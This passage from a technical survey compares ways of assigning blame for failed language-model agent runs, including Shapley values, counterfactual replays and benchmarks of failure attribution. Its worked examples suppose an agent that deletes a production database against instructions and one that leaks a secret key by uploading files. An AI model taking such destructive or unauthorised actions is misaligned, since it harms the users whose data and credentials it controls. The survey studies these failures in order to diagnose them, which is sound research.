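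$$\phi_i = \sum_{A \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|A|!\,(n-|A|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(A \cup \{i\}) - v(A)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the steps in $A$ come before step $i$.

In the deletion case, the first deletion in the random order is enough for the loss, and the second adds nothing. Each deletion comes first in one of the two orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

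The three steps in the leak case can occur in six orders. The upload completes the leak in the four orders where at least one copy of the key comes before it. Each copy completes the leak only in the order where the upload comes first and that copy second. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for the upload and 1/6 for each copy. With $m$ copies of the key instead of two, the upload gets $m/(m+1)$ and each copy gets $1/(m(m+1))$, while the degree of responsibility of each copy is $1/m$.

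| Case | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, coarse model | Steps 2 and 5: 1/2 each | Steps 2 and 5: 1/2 each |
| Deletion, fine model | Step 2: 0; step 5: 1, or 1/2 if $J$ may not be frozen | Steps 2 and 5: 1/2 each |
| Leak | Steps 2 and 5: 1/2 each; step 9: 1 | Steps 2 and 5: 1/6 each; step 9: 2/3 |
| Repeated command, coarse model | Steps 2 and 5: 1/2 each | Steps 2 and 5: 1/2 each |
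| Loss that required deleting both a database and its backups | Each deletion: 1 | Each deletion: 1/2 |

If the failure requires at least one of the steps, the Shapley values sum to 1. This is convenient for dividing a bill, but the values don't show whether correcting one step would have prevented the failure. When a loss requires deleting both a database and its backups, each deletion gets 1/2, just as it does when either deletion is enough. In the earlier email example, five spam messages get 1/5 each whatever the provider's limit. Each message's degree of responsibility, however, is 1/3 if three messages trigger a suspension and 1 if all five are needed.

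Steps 2 and 5 tie in the deletion case because the Shapley value satisfies symmetry, which requires equal values for two players who make the same difference to every group they could join. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* lists symmetry among the four axioms that together uniquely determine the Shapley value. The two steps make the same difference to every group, so the preempted step scores as much as the preempting one. Any other score based only on whether the failure occurs in each of the four combinations would also give them a tie.

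### What would separate the two deletions

A more detailed outcome breaks the tie, but not satisfactorily. Suppose $v$ measures how many hours the database is missing before 08:00. The database is missing for 11 hours if step 5 is taken, with or without step 2, and for 8 hours if only step 2's midnight job runs. The Shapley value of step 5 is 7 hours, the average of 11 and 3, and that of step 2 is 4 hours, the average of 8 and 0. Step 5 now ranks first, but step 2 still gets more than a third of the total even though its job deleted nothing.

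Adding the deletions only in the order the agent took them is worse, because step 2 then gets the whole score. Scheduling the job in that step already guarantees that the database will be gone by morning.

The missing information is what the job actually did at midnight and a rule for using that fact. If the investigator holds $J$ at 0 while computing $v$, the database is lost exactly when step 5 is present, so the Shapley value of step 5 is 1 and that of step 2 is 0. But the rule can't be to hold every intermediate variable at its actual value. Holding $G$ at 1 would make the database gone at 21:00 even without either step, leaving no effect to divide between them. The investigator still has to decide which variables to hold fixed, and a definition of cause has to specify this too.

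### Decisions that depend on earlier ones

In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) score several agents who act in turn or together and each see only part of the situation. Each agent chooses its actions based on an *information state*, which encodes what the agent uses from its past actions and observations.

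In the causal model of a run, every state, observation, information state and action is a function of earlier variables and a random draw. An action, for example, is a function of the agent's current information state and a draw. To find out what would have happened after a different action, a regenerated replay with the same luck keeps all the draws from the actual run, replaces the action and recomputes everything that follows.

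The probabilities of each action and state don't fully determine these functions, and different choices of function can give different answers about what would have happened. In their experiments, Triantafyllou and colleagues use a class of models in which a what-if result can differ from the actual one only if the intervention makes the new result more likely relative to the actual one.

One of their examples has a single agent who acts twice. An assassin has two chances to poison a glass of water and always takes the second if the water isn't poisoned yet. He poisons it at the first chance, holds back at the second, and the victim dies. Saving the victim would require removing the first poisoning and also keeping the assassin from making up for it later. The smallest set of actions that passes the but-for test therefore contains both the poisoning and the holding back. Triantafyllou and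 colleagues find it odd to call holding back part of the cause of death. They propose two requirements:

- *Counterfactual eligibility*: an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have been in the same information state under the contingency used to test the cause.
- *Actual cause-witness minimality*: a cause and its contingency, taken together, must not contain a smaller cause and contingency.

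The second requirement comes from a case where a bodyguard puts an antidote in the water and an assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead. Halpern's modified definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of death, because putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim if the poison had stayed there. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard couldn't have saved the victim.

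Their own definition starts with a smallest set of actions that passes the but-for test. The cause consists of the actions in that set whose information states would have stayed the same, and the other actions are its contingency. The poisoning is then the cause of death, under the contingency that the assassin also holds back at the second chance.

They compared this definition with the but-for test and the modified definition in a card game between two teams of two. In each round, the players bid cards for a prize, and the team with the higher total wins it. One team consisted of agents that followed fixed rules, and its opponents played partly at random. For each deck size from 4 to 8 cards, the researchers searched exhaustively for causes in 50 games that the agents' team failed to win. They limited each cause and its contingency to four actions in total.

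With six cards, the two agents take 12 actions per game. In most games, at least two actions belonged to a cause that broke the eligibility requirement under the modified definition, and at least three did under the but-for test. Most games also had at least 13 causes under the modified definition, at least four of which broke the minimality requirement. Correcting the violations changed the agents' responsibility scores by up to 50% to 112% in total, depending on the scoring method. The new definition satisfies both requirements by construction, so the experiment measures how often the choice of definition matters but doesn't test which definition is right.

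Their version of the degree of responsibility also differs in counting frozen actions, which the contingency holds at their actual values. It divides the number of an agent's actions in a cause by the combined size of the cause and its contingency. The assassin scores 1/2 if he had a standing plan to try again and 1 if he didn't. On Chockler and Halpern's definition he scores 1 either way, because he didn't in fact try again. Triantafyllou and colleagues object that an agent shouldn't be able to lower its score by planning more misdeeds. They propose a family of scores that ignore an agent's own actions in the contingency and take a weighted average over the causes found.

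Their way of building a model carries over directly to a single agent's run, but their scores for whole agents do not. If only one agent is acting, its score under the new measures is always 1 for any failure its actions caused, so an investigator would have to score the steps instead.

The definition itself also gives the wrong result in the deletion case. Suppose the agent would have deleted the database at 21:00 whether or not it had scheduled a job. The two deletions then form a smallest set that passes the but-for test. If the agent's information state includes its full history, removing step 2 changes that state at step 5. Step 5 therefore goes into the contingency, and step 2 becomes the only cause, although its job deleted nothing. In the leak case, the same reasoning counts the first copy of the key as a cause and excludes the second.

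More generally, for an agent that remembers everything, the definition keeps only the earliest step in each such set. This makes sense when the later step responds to the earlier one, as in the assassin's case, but the agent's record can change without its reasons changing. The investigator could instead limit the information state to what affects the decision. The two deletions would then be a joint cause, which is better but still leaves them tied. The investigator can't break the tie by freezing $J$, because Triantafyllou and colleagues allow only actions in a contingency and $J$ is a result.

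### Sampling causes and contingencies

The 2026 framework doesn't look for one contingency that reveals a cause but averages over many. To score a step, its basic method repeats three operations:

1. Draw a random set of candidate causes that includes the step, and a random set of other variables, called witnesses, to hold at their actual values.
2. Run the model twice with the same random noise, once with the candidates as they were and once with alternative values. Hold the witnesses fixed in both runs.
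3. Record a 1 if the failure occurs in the first run but not in the second, and a 0 otherwise.

The score is the average of these results, multiplied by the probability of drawing the step as a candidate.

The framework's main example shows why the witnesses matter. A bank checks the credit of 20% of women and 90% of men who apply for a loan, and rejects everyone it doesn't check. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit. Without witnesses, her credit scores higher (0.240) than her gender (0.210), although the bank probably never checked her credit. With witnesses, some of the draws hold fixed whether she failed a credit check, and her gender scores 0.263 and her credit 0.199. Her credit keeps a positive score by design, because the bank may have checked it.

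The deletion case needs no random noise, so its scores can be worked out by hand. Add a harmless step, such as listing a directory, and draw each of the seven non-empty sets of the three steps equally often. The table compares draws that never hold $J$ fixed with draws that hold it at 0 half the time:

| Step | $J$ never held | $J$ held at 0 half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Step 5, the direct deletion | 2/7 | 3/7 |
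| Step 2, scheduling the job | 2/7 | 2/7 |
| Listing a directory | 1/7 | 3/14 |

Holding $J$ fixed breaks the tie in the right direction, but the harmless step also scores above zero because some draws remove it together with step 5. The framework's tests correct for this by subtracting the score of a variable known to have no effect. With $J$ held fixed half the time, this correction leaves scores of 3/14 for step 5 and 1/14 for step 2.

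Step 2 still has a positive score only because some draws remove both deletions. Drawing one step at a time would reduce its score to 0, but it would also reduce the score of each copy of the key in the leak case to 0. It is better to discard any set of candidates that contains a smaller sufficient set, which is how the framework reaches the same verdicts as Halpern's modified definition. This removes the pair of deletions but keeps the pair of steps that write the key.

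The choice of witnesses also affects the size of the scores. If $G$ is a possible witness as well as $J$, and each is held half the time, all three scores in the right-hand column are halved, because holding the database gone at 21:00 hides the effect of every step. The ranking stays the same, but comparing scores from models with different witnesses would be misleading.

The framework's synthetic test combines several patterns in one numerical outcome. Two variables contribute in proportion to their values, and two others form an overdetermined pair in which only the larger counts. Another contributes only while a gate is open, and a control variable has no effect. The researchers generated 500 events and chose two. In one, the gate was closed and the pair's values were nearly equal, and in the other, the gate was open and one of the pair was clearly larger. They made 20,000 draws per intervention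 and checked ten expected patterns, such as a preempted variable scoring no higher than the control. All ten held, allowing a margin of about 0.151 for sampling noise.

The preempted variable in this test is the one behind the closed gate. This differs from late preemption because the gate blocks the variable's contribution from the start, whereas the midnight job is ready to run until the database is gone. The test of the overdetermined pair also differs from the leak case, where neither copy of the key is larger than the other.

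A separate benchmark scales up the rock-throwing problem and comes closer to late preemption. With a limit of 60 minutes, an exact search for causes timed out at about 17 variables. The sampling method continued to somewhere between 73 and 145 variables, and gave the correct attribution more than 85% of the time up to about 60. Its main risk is that only a few sets of witnesses may reveal a cause. Sampling can then miss them or take as long as an exhaustive search.

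## Judging logs of language-model agents

Researchers who diagnose failed language-model agents usually look for one step to blame. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) established this approach with Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 systems in which agents take turns to act. Three experts read the logs and marked one responsible agent and one step in each. They chose the step by a version of the but-for test, which two redundant steps can both fail.

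### The decisive step

The idea of a decisive error, a mistake whose correction would turn failure into success, comes from Zhang and colleagues. If a run has several, they label the earliest. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, write this as a set. Let $\mathcal{R}(\tau, t)$ be the run $\tau$ with step $t$ corrected and the steps before it unchanged. Then

$$\mathcal{K}(\tau) = \{\,t : \tau \text{ fails and } \mathcal{R}(\tau, t) \text{ succeeds}\,\}, \qquad t^* = \min \mathcal{K}(\tau)$$

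and $t^*$ is the decisive step. Xia and colleagues define $t^*$ only if $\mathcal{K}(\tau)$ has at least one member. In a frozen replay, the set is empty for the deletion case and the repeated command. In the leak case it contains only step 9, since publishing the files without the key would have been enough.

The definitions differ on what happens after the corrected step. Xia and colleagues let the same agents carry on from there. In Zhang and colleagues' definition, the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, similarly let the rest of the run unfold correctly. The choice matters in the deletion case:

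| What follows the correction | Step 2 corrected | Step 5 corrected | Decisive step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded actions | Lost at 21:00 | Lost at midnight | None |
| The agent's new choices, if it would delete the database anyway | Lost at 21:00 | Lost at midnight | None |
| The agent's new choices, if only the schedule prompts step 5 | Saved | Lost at midnight | Step 2 |
| Only correct actions | Saved | Saved, if the agent cancels the job | Step 2 |

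Correcting both deletions and crediting only the earlier one gives an answer for the last row. Taken literally, this reading also counts harmless mistakes as decisive. Suppose the agent misspelled a comment at step 1 and later deleted the database. Correcting the misspelling and every later mistake would save the database, so the misspelling would be the decisive step. Zhang and colleagues presumably mean that only the actions affected by the correction should change, but their wording doesn't make this clear.

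### Labels, sets and repeated repairs

Most of these methods apply the definition by having a person or a language model read the log and estimate which correction would have worked, without rerunning anything. Zhang and colleagues told their annotators to pick a single agent even if none had made an obvious mistake. They gave language models the same instruction and also asked for the step at which that agent first went wrong. Xia and colleagues use almost the same prompt for their judge model. A judge that follows this prompt cannot report that two steps were each enough to cause the failure.

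In another mode, the judge reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first serious error. If it marks scheduling the deletion as a serious error, it stops at step 2 and never reads step 5.

Xia and colleagues also use several other models to check the judge's answer. Each model outputs a step and a confidence score, and the system selects the step with the highest total confidence. If step 5 gets 1.6 and step 2 gets 1.5, the system returns step 5, just as it would if every model had chosen step 5. A split vote could be a sign that the run contains two redundant steps, but this procedure doesn't report the split.

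Models have become much better at reproducing the labels. The best method Zhang and colleagues tried in 2025 found the labelled step in 14.2% of cases. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 52.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra on the benchmark's shorter logs and 35.7% on its longer ones, and 50.8% and 35.7% for Claude Opus 5. When a run has redundant steps, though, a match with the label shows only that the model follows the same convention as the annotators.

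Yeh and colleagues predict a set of steps that contributed to the failure, rather than a single label. They train a small model only on successful runs, then use it to flag steps that depart from the patterns it learned. One of their reasons is that methods that correct a single step can't capture compound errors. This is clearest for redundant errors, since the single-step test would find both steps of an "and" failure. However, the set {2, 5} doesn't show whether the leak needed both copies of the key or only one.

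A log can contain many possible causes of failure. Qi and colleagues found 381 errors in a sample of 50 failed runs, or 7.62 per run, although each run had only one labelled critical error. Of the other 331, the agents later repaired 205, 22 remained but had no effect, and 104, about two per run, persisted to the end of the run. Some of these 104 may have been enough to cause the failure without the labelled error, but the annotation doesn't test for that.

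Their diagnostic method could choose either step 2 or step 5 in the deletion case, depending on how it groups errors. It treats errors that violate the same instruction or fact as one instance. Both deletions violate an instruction to keep the production database, so they might form a single instance that begins at step 2. If the method treated them separately, it would probably discard step 2, because the scheduled job did not affect the outcome, and choose step 5. Grouping is reasonable for someone who wants to give the agent one piece of advice that covers both mistakes, but it doesn't help identify which command destroyed the data.

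In repeated repair, the investigator corrects one step, reruns the system, and diagnoses any failure that remains. Bernat, Grard and colleagues (2026) use part of this procedure in *MAGMA-GEN* to produce training data for simulated robots. A coaching model proposes a correction, the simulator returns to the state where the robot made its choice, and the robot continues from the corrected action. They keep the correction only if it helps the robot complete the current stage of its task. One method they compare against may correct and relaunch up to ten times for each subgoal.

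Such a filter can reject a correct diagnosis when another action would have caused the same failure. Blocking the deletion at 21:00 is a sensible repair, but the job still deletes the database at midnight, so the repair appears useless. *DoVer*, Ma and colleagues' debugging system, has the same problem. It tries each repair three times and counts the diagnosis behind it as refuted if, in at least two tries, the agents carry out the repair faithfully but make little progress. The correct claim that step 5 destroyed the database would therefore count as refuted.

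The investigator can solve this by leaving the first repair in place while looking for the next one. With step 5 blocked, the new log shows the job deleting the database, and the investigator can block that deletion too. Once the database survives, undoing each repair in turn shows whether both were necessary. Khan and colleagues' procedure similarly removes one primary cause after another.

### Frozen and regenerated replay

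Frozen replays can make steps look redundant when they aren't, and regenerated replays can hide real redundancy. If the agent in the leak case copied the second key from the first file, a frozen replay without step 2 still contains the second copy, so the two steps look redundant. A regenerated replay avoids this error. But when the mistake at step 5 is unrelated to step 2, the agent may happen not to repeat it in a regenerated replay without step 2, which makes step 2 look like a but-for cause.

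Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, compared the two kinds of replay on agents that answer questions through a series of searches. They started with runs that had produced the right answer, corrupted one fact in the results of a chosen search, and let the agent continue. For the runs that then failed, they tried to find the corrupted search by repairing one search at a time. The frozen method kept all the other recorded searches, while the regenerating method let the agent redo everything after the repair. Both started with the earliest search and stopped at the first repair that restored the right answer.

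| Corrupted search | Failed runs | Frozen replay found it | Regenerated replay found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 91 | 88% | 92% |
| Second | 51 | 59% | 14% |

The 14% probably reflects how regeneration works. When the method repairs the first search, the agent also repeats the second one with clean documents, so the corrupted fact disappears and the method identifies the first search as the cause. Pothuru and colleagues say only that the gap is compatible with the difference between the methods. They also explain how a frozen replay can go wrong. If the corrupted fact shaped a later search, repairing the original search may not restore the answer, but repairing the later one may.

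These figures show that rerunning from an early step is a poor way to test that step alone. They don't measure redundancy, since each run had one injected fault and would otherwise have succeeded. Some of the apparent repairs may also be luck, because Pothuru and colleagues had not yet run a control in which the agent resumes without any repair.

Both kinds of replay are worth running when two steps may be redundant. If removing step 2 still leaves the failure in a frozen replay but not in a regenerated one, either step 5 was a response to step 2 or the agent avoided the failure by chance in the regenerated replay. To tell which, the investigator can rerun the agent many times from just after step 2, with and without that step in its record, and count how often it deletes the database directly. If the two rates are similar, step 5 did not depend on step 2, and the two steps were in fact redundant.

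### Resampling a step

Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* keeps the recorded run up to a step, has the same agent choose that step again, and lets the agent continue to the end. Nobody has to supply a correct action. The effect of the step is the difference between the actual outcome and the average outcome of many such reruns. For a failed run, this is 1 minus the failure rate of the reruns.

Resampling a step also resamples every later step, so an early step that did no harm can have a large effect because the agent gets another chance at the later step that did the damage. Shah therefore picks the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval entirely above zero, rather than the step with the largest effect. Shah calls this step the point of commitment, because resampling after it no longer rescues the run.

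Shah tests a failure that requires two mistakes, but not a failure that either mistake alone would cause. The second case is easy to work out by hand. Suppose an agent makes each of two mistakes independently with probability 0.3, and in the actual run it made both.

Resampling the earlier step also resamples the later one. If the failure needs both mistakes, it recurs with probability $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$ after resampling both steps, and with probability 0.3 after resampling only the later step, which leaves the earlier mistake in place. If either mistake is enough, resampling both steps avoids the failure only when the agent makes neither mistake, which has probability $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$, and resampling only the later step never avoids it.

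| | "And" failure | "Or" failure |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the earlier step | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Effect of the later step | 0.70 | 0 |
| Step that Shah's rule names | The later one | The earlier one |
| Shapley value of each step | 0.455 | 0.245 |

The Shapley values, which average what each step adds to the failure, come from the failure rates when the investigator keeps some of the recorded steps and resamples the others. For the "and" failure, the rate is 0.09 with neither step kept, 0.3 with one and 1 with both, so each step has the value

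$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.3 - 0.09) + (1 - 0.3)\bigr] = 0.455$$

For the "or" failure, the three rates are 0.51, 1 and 1, which gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(1 - 0.51) + (1 - 1)\bigr] = 0.245$$

Shah's simulation of an "and" failure produced estimates of 0.44 and 0.45. The expected total was 0.91 for the same 0.3 chance of each mistake.

In the deletion case, Shah's rule therefore selects step 2, the preempted step. Resampling step 5 never saves the database because the job is already waiting, whereas resampling step 2 sometimes produces a run with no deletion. The rule correctly identifies when the loss became unavoidable, but not what destroyed the database.

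For the repeated command, the rule also selects step 2. In the leak case, the result depends on how freely the agent decided to publish. If the agent might have held back at step 9, the rule selects step 9. If the user had asked for the upload and the agent was certain to comply, only step 2 has an effect.

An investigator can't detect the redundancy from the single-step effects either. The later step's effect is 0 whether the step was redundant or harmless. The earlier step's effect would be 0.70 instead of 0.49 if only that step mattered, but an investigator couldn't tell the two cases apart by this difference without knowing how often the agent makes each mistake. The later step's Shapley value, however, is 0 if the step was harmless and 0.245 if it was redundant, because part of the calculation keeps the later mistake and resamples the earlier one.

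An agent that usually makes the same mistakes is harder to diagnose. If each of two mistakes has probability 0.9 and either is enough to cause failure, the effect of the earlier step is $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$. Unless the investigator runs hundreds of repetitions, they probably won't identify any step with the rule.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, use a related measure. They restart a coding agent from points along a failed run, estimate its probability of success from each one, and treat the step with the largest drop as decisive. In the example with 0.3, the probability of success in an "and" failure falls from 0.91 to 0.70 after the earlier step and to 0 after the later one, so the later step is decisive. In an "or" failure it falls from 0.49 to 0 after the earlier step and stays there, so the earlier step is decisive. This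 measure would also select step 2 in the deletion case.

Shen and colleagues used their measure to check the steps that four language models had labelled as the first mistake in 47 failed runs. Of the 95 labelled steps they tested, 64 showed no drop. They conclude that the models often point to steps where nothing was lost. That is probably right in many cases, but redundancy could explain others. In the deletion case, a model that named step 5 would have correctly identified what destroyed the database, but the measure would show no drop because the scheduled job had already made success impossible.

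The same limitation applies to any step after what Shen and colleagues call the point of no return, from which they are confident that the probability of success stays below 0.15. They found that 43 of the 162 labels fall after this point. They didn't correct pairs of steps, so their data can't show how many of these labels identify a redundant cause.

They also divide failures into *cliffs*, in which a single step accounts for at least half of the total drop, and *erosion*, in which the drop is more gradual. Of the 47 runs, 17 were cliffs and 30 were erosion. If either of two mistakes guarantees failure and little else affects the outcome, the run counts as a cliff at the earlier mistake. The steps after a cliff are therefore a good place to look for a second cause, though this measure does not flag them.

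### Several repairs that each work

Ma and colleagues reviewed the labels of 29 Who&When cases and considered 14 of them uncertain, some for more than one reason. In nine of the 14, the system had made several attempts at the task within one session, each with its own plan and mistakes. In five, two agents had both contributed to the problem, for instance when one gave an impossible instruction and the other clicked on something unrelated. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 agreed with 7% of the uncertain labels and 53% of the others.

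*DoVer* therefore divides a session into attempts and diagnoses each one separately. For each diagnosis, it edits the plan or an instruction at the suspected step and reruns the system from there. On the two sets of tasks taken from Who&When, 17.6% of the repaired attempts succeeded. The rate was 27.5% on easier tasks from the same source as some of the Who&When tasks, and 49.0% on mathematics problems.

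Ma and colleagues found that several repairs could each rescue the same task. This suggests an "and" failure, in which each mistake is a but-for cause, rather than an overdetermined one.

A log with two mistakes can show an "and" failure or an "or" failure, depending on what counts as the failure. Suppose a system searches two websites for a train time and misreads both pages. If it reports a time as soon as it has read one page correctly, both misreadings were needed for the wrong answer. If it answers only if the two pages agree, either misreading is enough to leave the user without a time, provided the two misreadings differ.

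Two repairs that each fail alone but succeed together would be evidence of redundancy. *DoVer* doesn't look for this, because it tests each repair in a separate rerun. Of its 99 diagnoses for the more difficult Who&When tasks, those from the GAIA benchmark, it counted 21 as refuted, but some of these could have correctly identified a mistake that was redundant with another. Another 57 were inconclusive, mostly because the agents couldn't carry out the repair, such as when they had no tool for scrolling to the bottom of a page.

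### Benchmarks with injected errors

Later benchmarks avoid some of the uncertainty in human labels by injecting errors into runs. The largest of these is Who&When Pro, with 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast*, Who&When Pro's creators inject one error into a successful run and keep the result only if the run then fails. The original run succeeded without the error, so the labelled step passes the but-for test by construction. This also means that no mistake already in the original run can have been enough to cause the failure.

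This rules out two independent mistakes like those in the standard deletion case, but not every form of redundancy. The agent chooses its later steps after the injected error and may respond to it with another mistake. Suppose the injected error is the scheduled deletion at step 2, and the agent sees the schedule and deletes the database at 21:00, in step 5. The benchmark labels step 2 as the error, and that is the right place to intervene, but step 5 destroyed the data. In a frozen replay, the two steps are redundant. The agent could also make an unrelated mistake by chance after the injection. A method that scored perfectly on this benchmark might therefore still handle late preemption badly.

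Benchmarks with several errors per run allow more redundancy. Xia and colleagues describe Aegis-Bench, which has 24,843 injected errors in 9,533 failed runs, or about 2.6 per run. Two of the errors in a run could each have been enough to make it fail. However, the task is to identify the responsible agent and the type of error, so a good score wouldn't show that a method can identify redundant steps.

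Benchmarks of natural failures can contain any kind of redundancy, but their labels don't show it. Qi and colleagues built one from 486 failed runs and accepted a label if at least two of three annotators chose the same step. Agreement was almost perfect for tasks that involve tools and conversations with users, with a kappa of 0.91, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.67 for long programming tasks. High agreement shows that the annotators consistently applied their rule, which was to choose the earliest responsible mistake whether or not there was another. A failure could therefore have had more than one sufficient cause even if the annotators agreed on its label.

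Researchers could build a benchmark for redundancy by extending the method of Who&When Pro. They would inject two errors into the same successful run, first separately and then together, and keep the pair if the run failed all three times. They would also have to record what each error did when both were present, to distinguish late preemption from overdetermination.

### How closely a replay must match the run

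The four-run test assumes that a replay fails whenever the remaining steps are enough for the failure. With language models this isn't guaranteed, even if nobody edits the run. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, repeated 536 failed runs with the model's temperature, a setting for how randomly it chooses its words, at zero:

| Kind of replay | Same failure in a single try | Same failure in all three tries |
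|---|---|---|
| Full rerun from the start | 67.97% | 41.42% |
| Recorded steps up to a chosen point, then live | 80.78% | 52.43% |

When the original failure did not recur, the system had usually failed in another way. None of the three tested repair methods that restart the whole task rescued more than 6.90% of the runs within three attempts. An investigator who treats all failures as the same will therefore find much more redundancy than one who asks whether a particular database is gone.

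These rates make a single round of the four-run test unreliable. The test detects a redundant pair only if the failure recurs in an unedited replay, in a replay without the first step, and in a replay without the second. If edited replays reproduce the failure about as often as unedited ones do, it will recur in all three only about 52% of the time, so a single round would miss nearly half of the redundant pairs.

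An investigator can repeat each kind of replay and compare failure rates, but this takes many replays. Establishing redundancy means showing that removing either step alone makes little or no difference, which takes more data than showing that removing both makes a large difference. With 32 replays of each kind and failure rates of around 80%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two rates is about 19 percentage points. Testing one pair at this precision takes 128 replays. Testing every pair in a run of 50 steps could take about 41,000, whereas Shen and colleagues used 15,576 for all 47 of their runs. It makes more sense to pick a few suspicious pairs from the log first and test only those.

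Some of the noise is avoidable in a simulator. Bernat and colleagues draw the random disturbances, such as a slipping grasp, once and use the same ones in every branch they compare. A difference between two branches is then less likely to be due to chance.

Replays can also differ from the original run because they start from an incomplete copy of its state. Shen and colleagues rebuilt each state by repeating the recorded commands and checking the results and changed files against the log. This worked for 70 of 94 runs. The researchers excluded the other 24, which printed values that changed each time.

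Copies restored from a saved state can behave identically to each other even though the saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this with tools that fail at random. A fixed script chose the actions, so any differences came from the replay and not from a language model. They saved 24 states and restored each one five times. The five copies always behaved identically, but they differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 cases when the tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when the tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because the saved state didn't include the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored this position too, all 24 cases matched the live run.

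The investigator therefore needs to compare an unedited replay with the original run, as well as check that restored copies agree with each other. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that several methods that rerun agents, including *Causal Agent Replay*, *DoVer* and Who&When Pro, don't report how often their replays match.

Comparing only the final outcomes isn't enough either. In the same experiment, the final score was identical in every condition because the script retried a tool when it failed. For late preemption, such agreement could hide the process the test is supposed to find. Suppose the saved state of the deletion case includes the database but not the scheduler's list of pending jobs. If the investigator removes step 5, the database survives until morning, and step 5 wrongly looks like a but-for cause. More repetitions won't help, because the job is missing from every copy. An unedited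 replay also ends as expected, because step 5 deletes the database at 21:00 and it is still gone at 08:00. The only sign of the problem is that the scheduler's log is missing the error expected at midnight.
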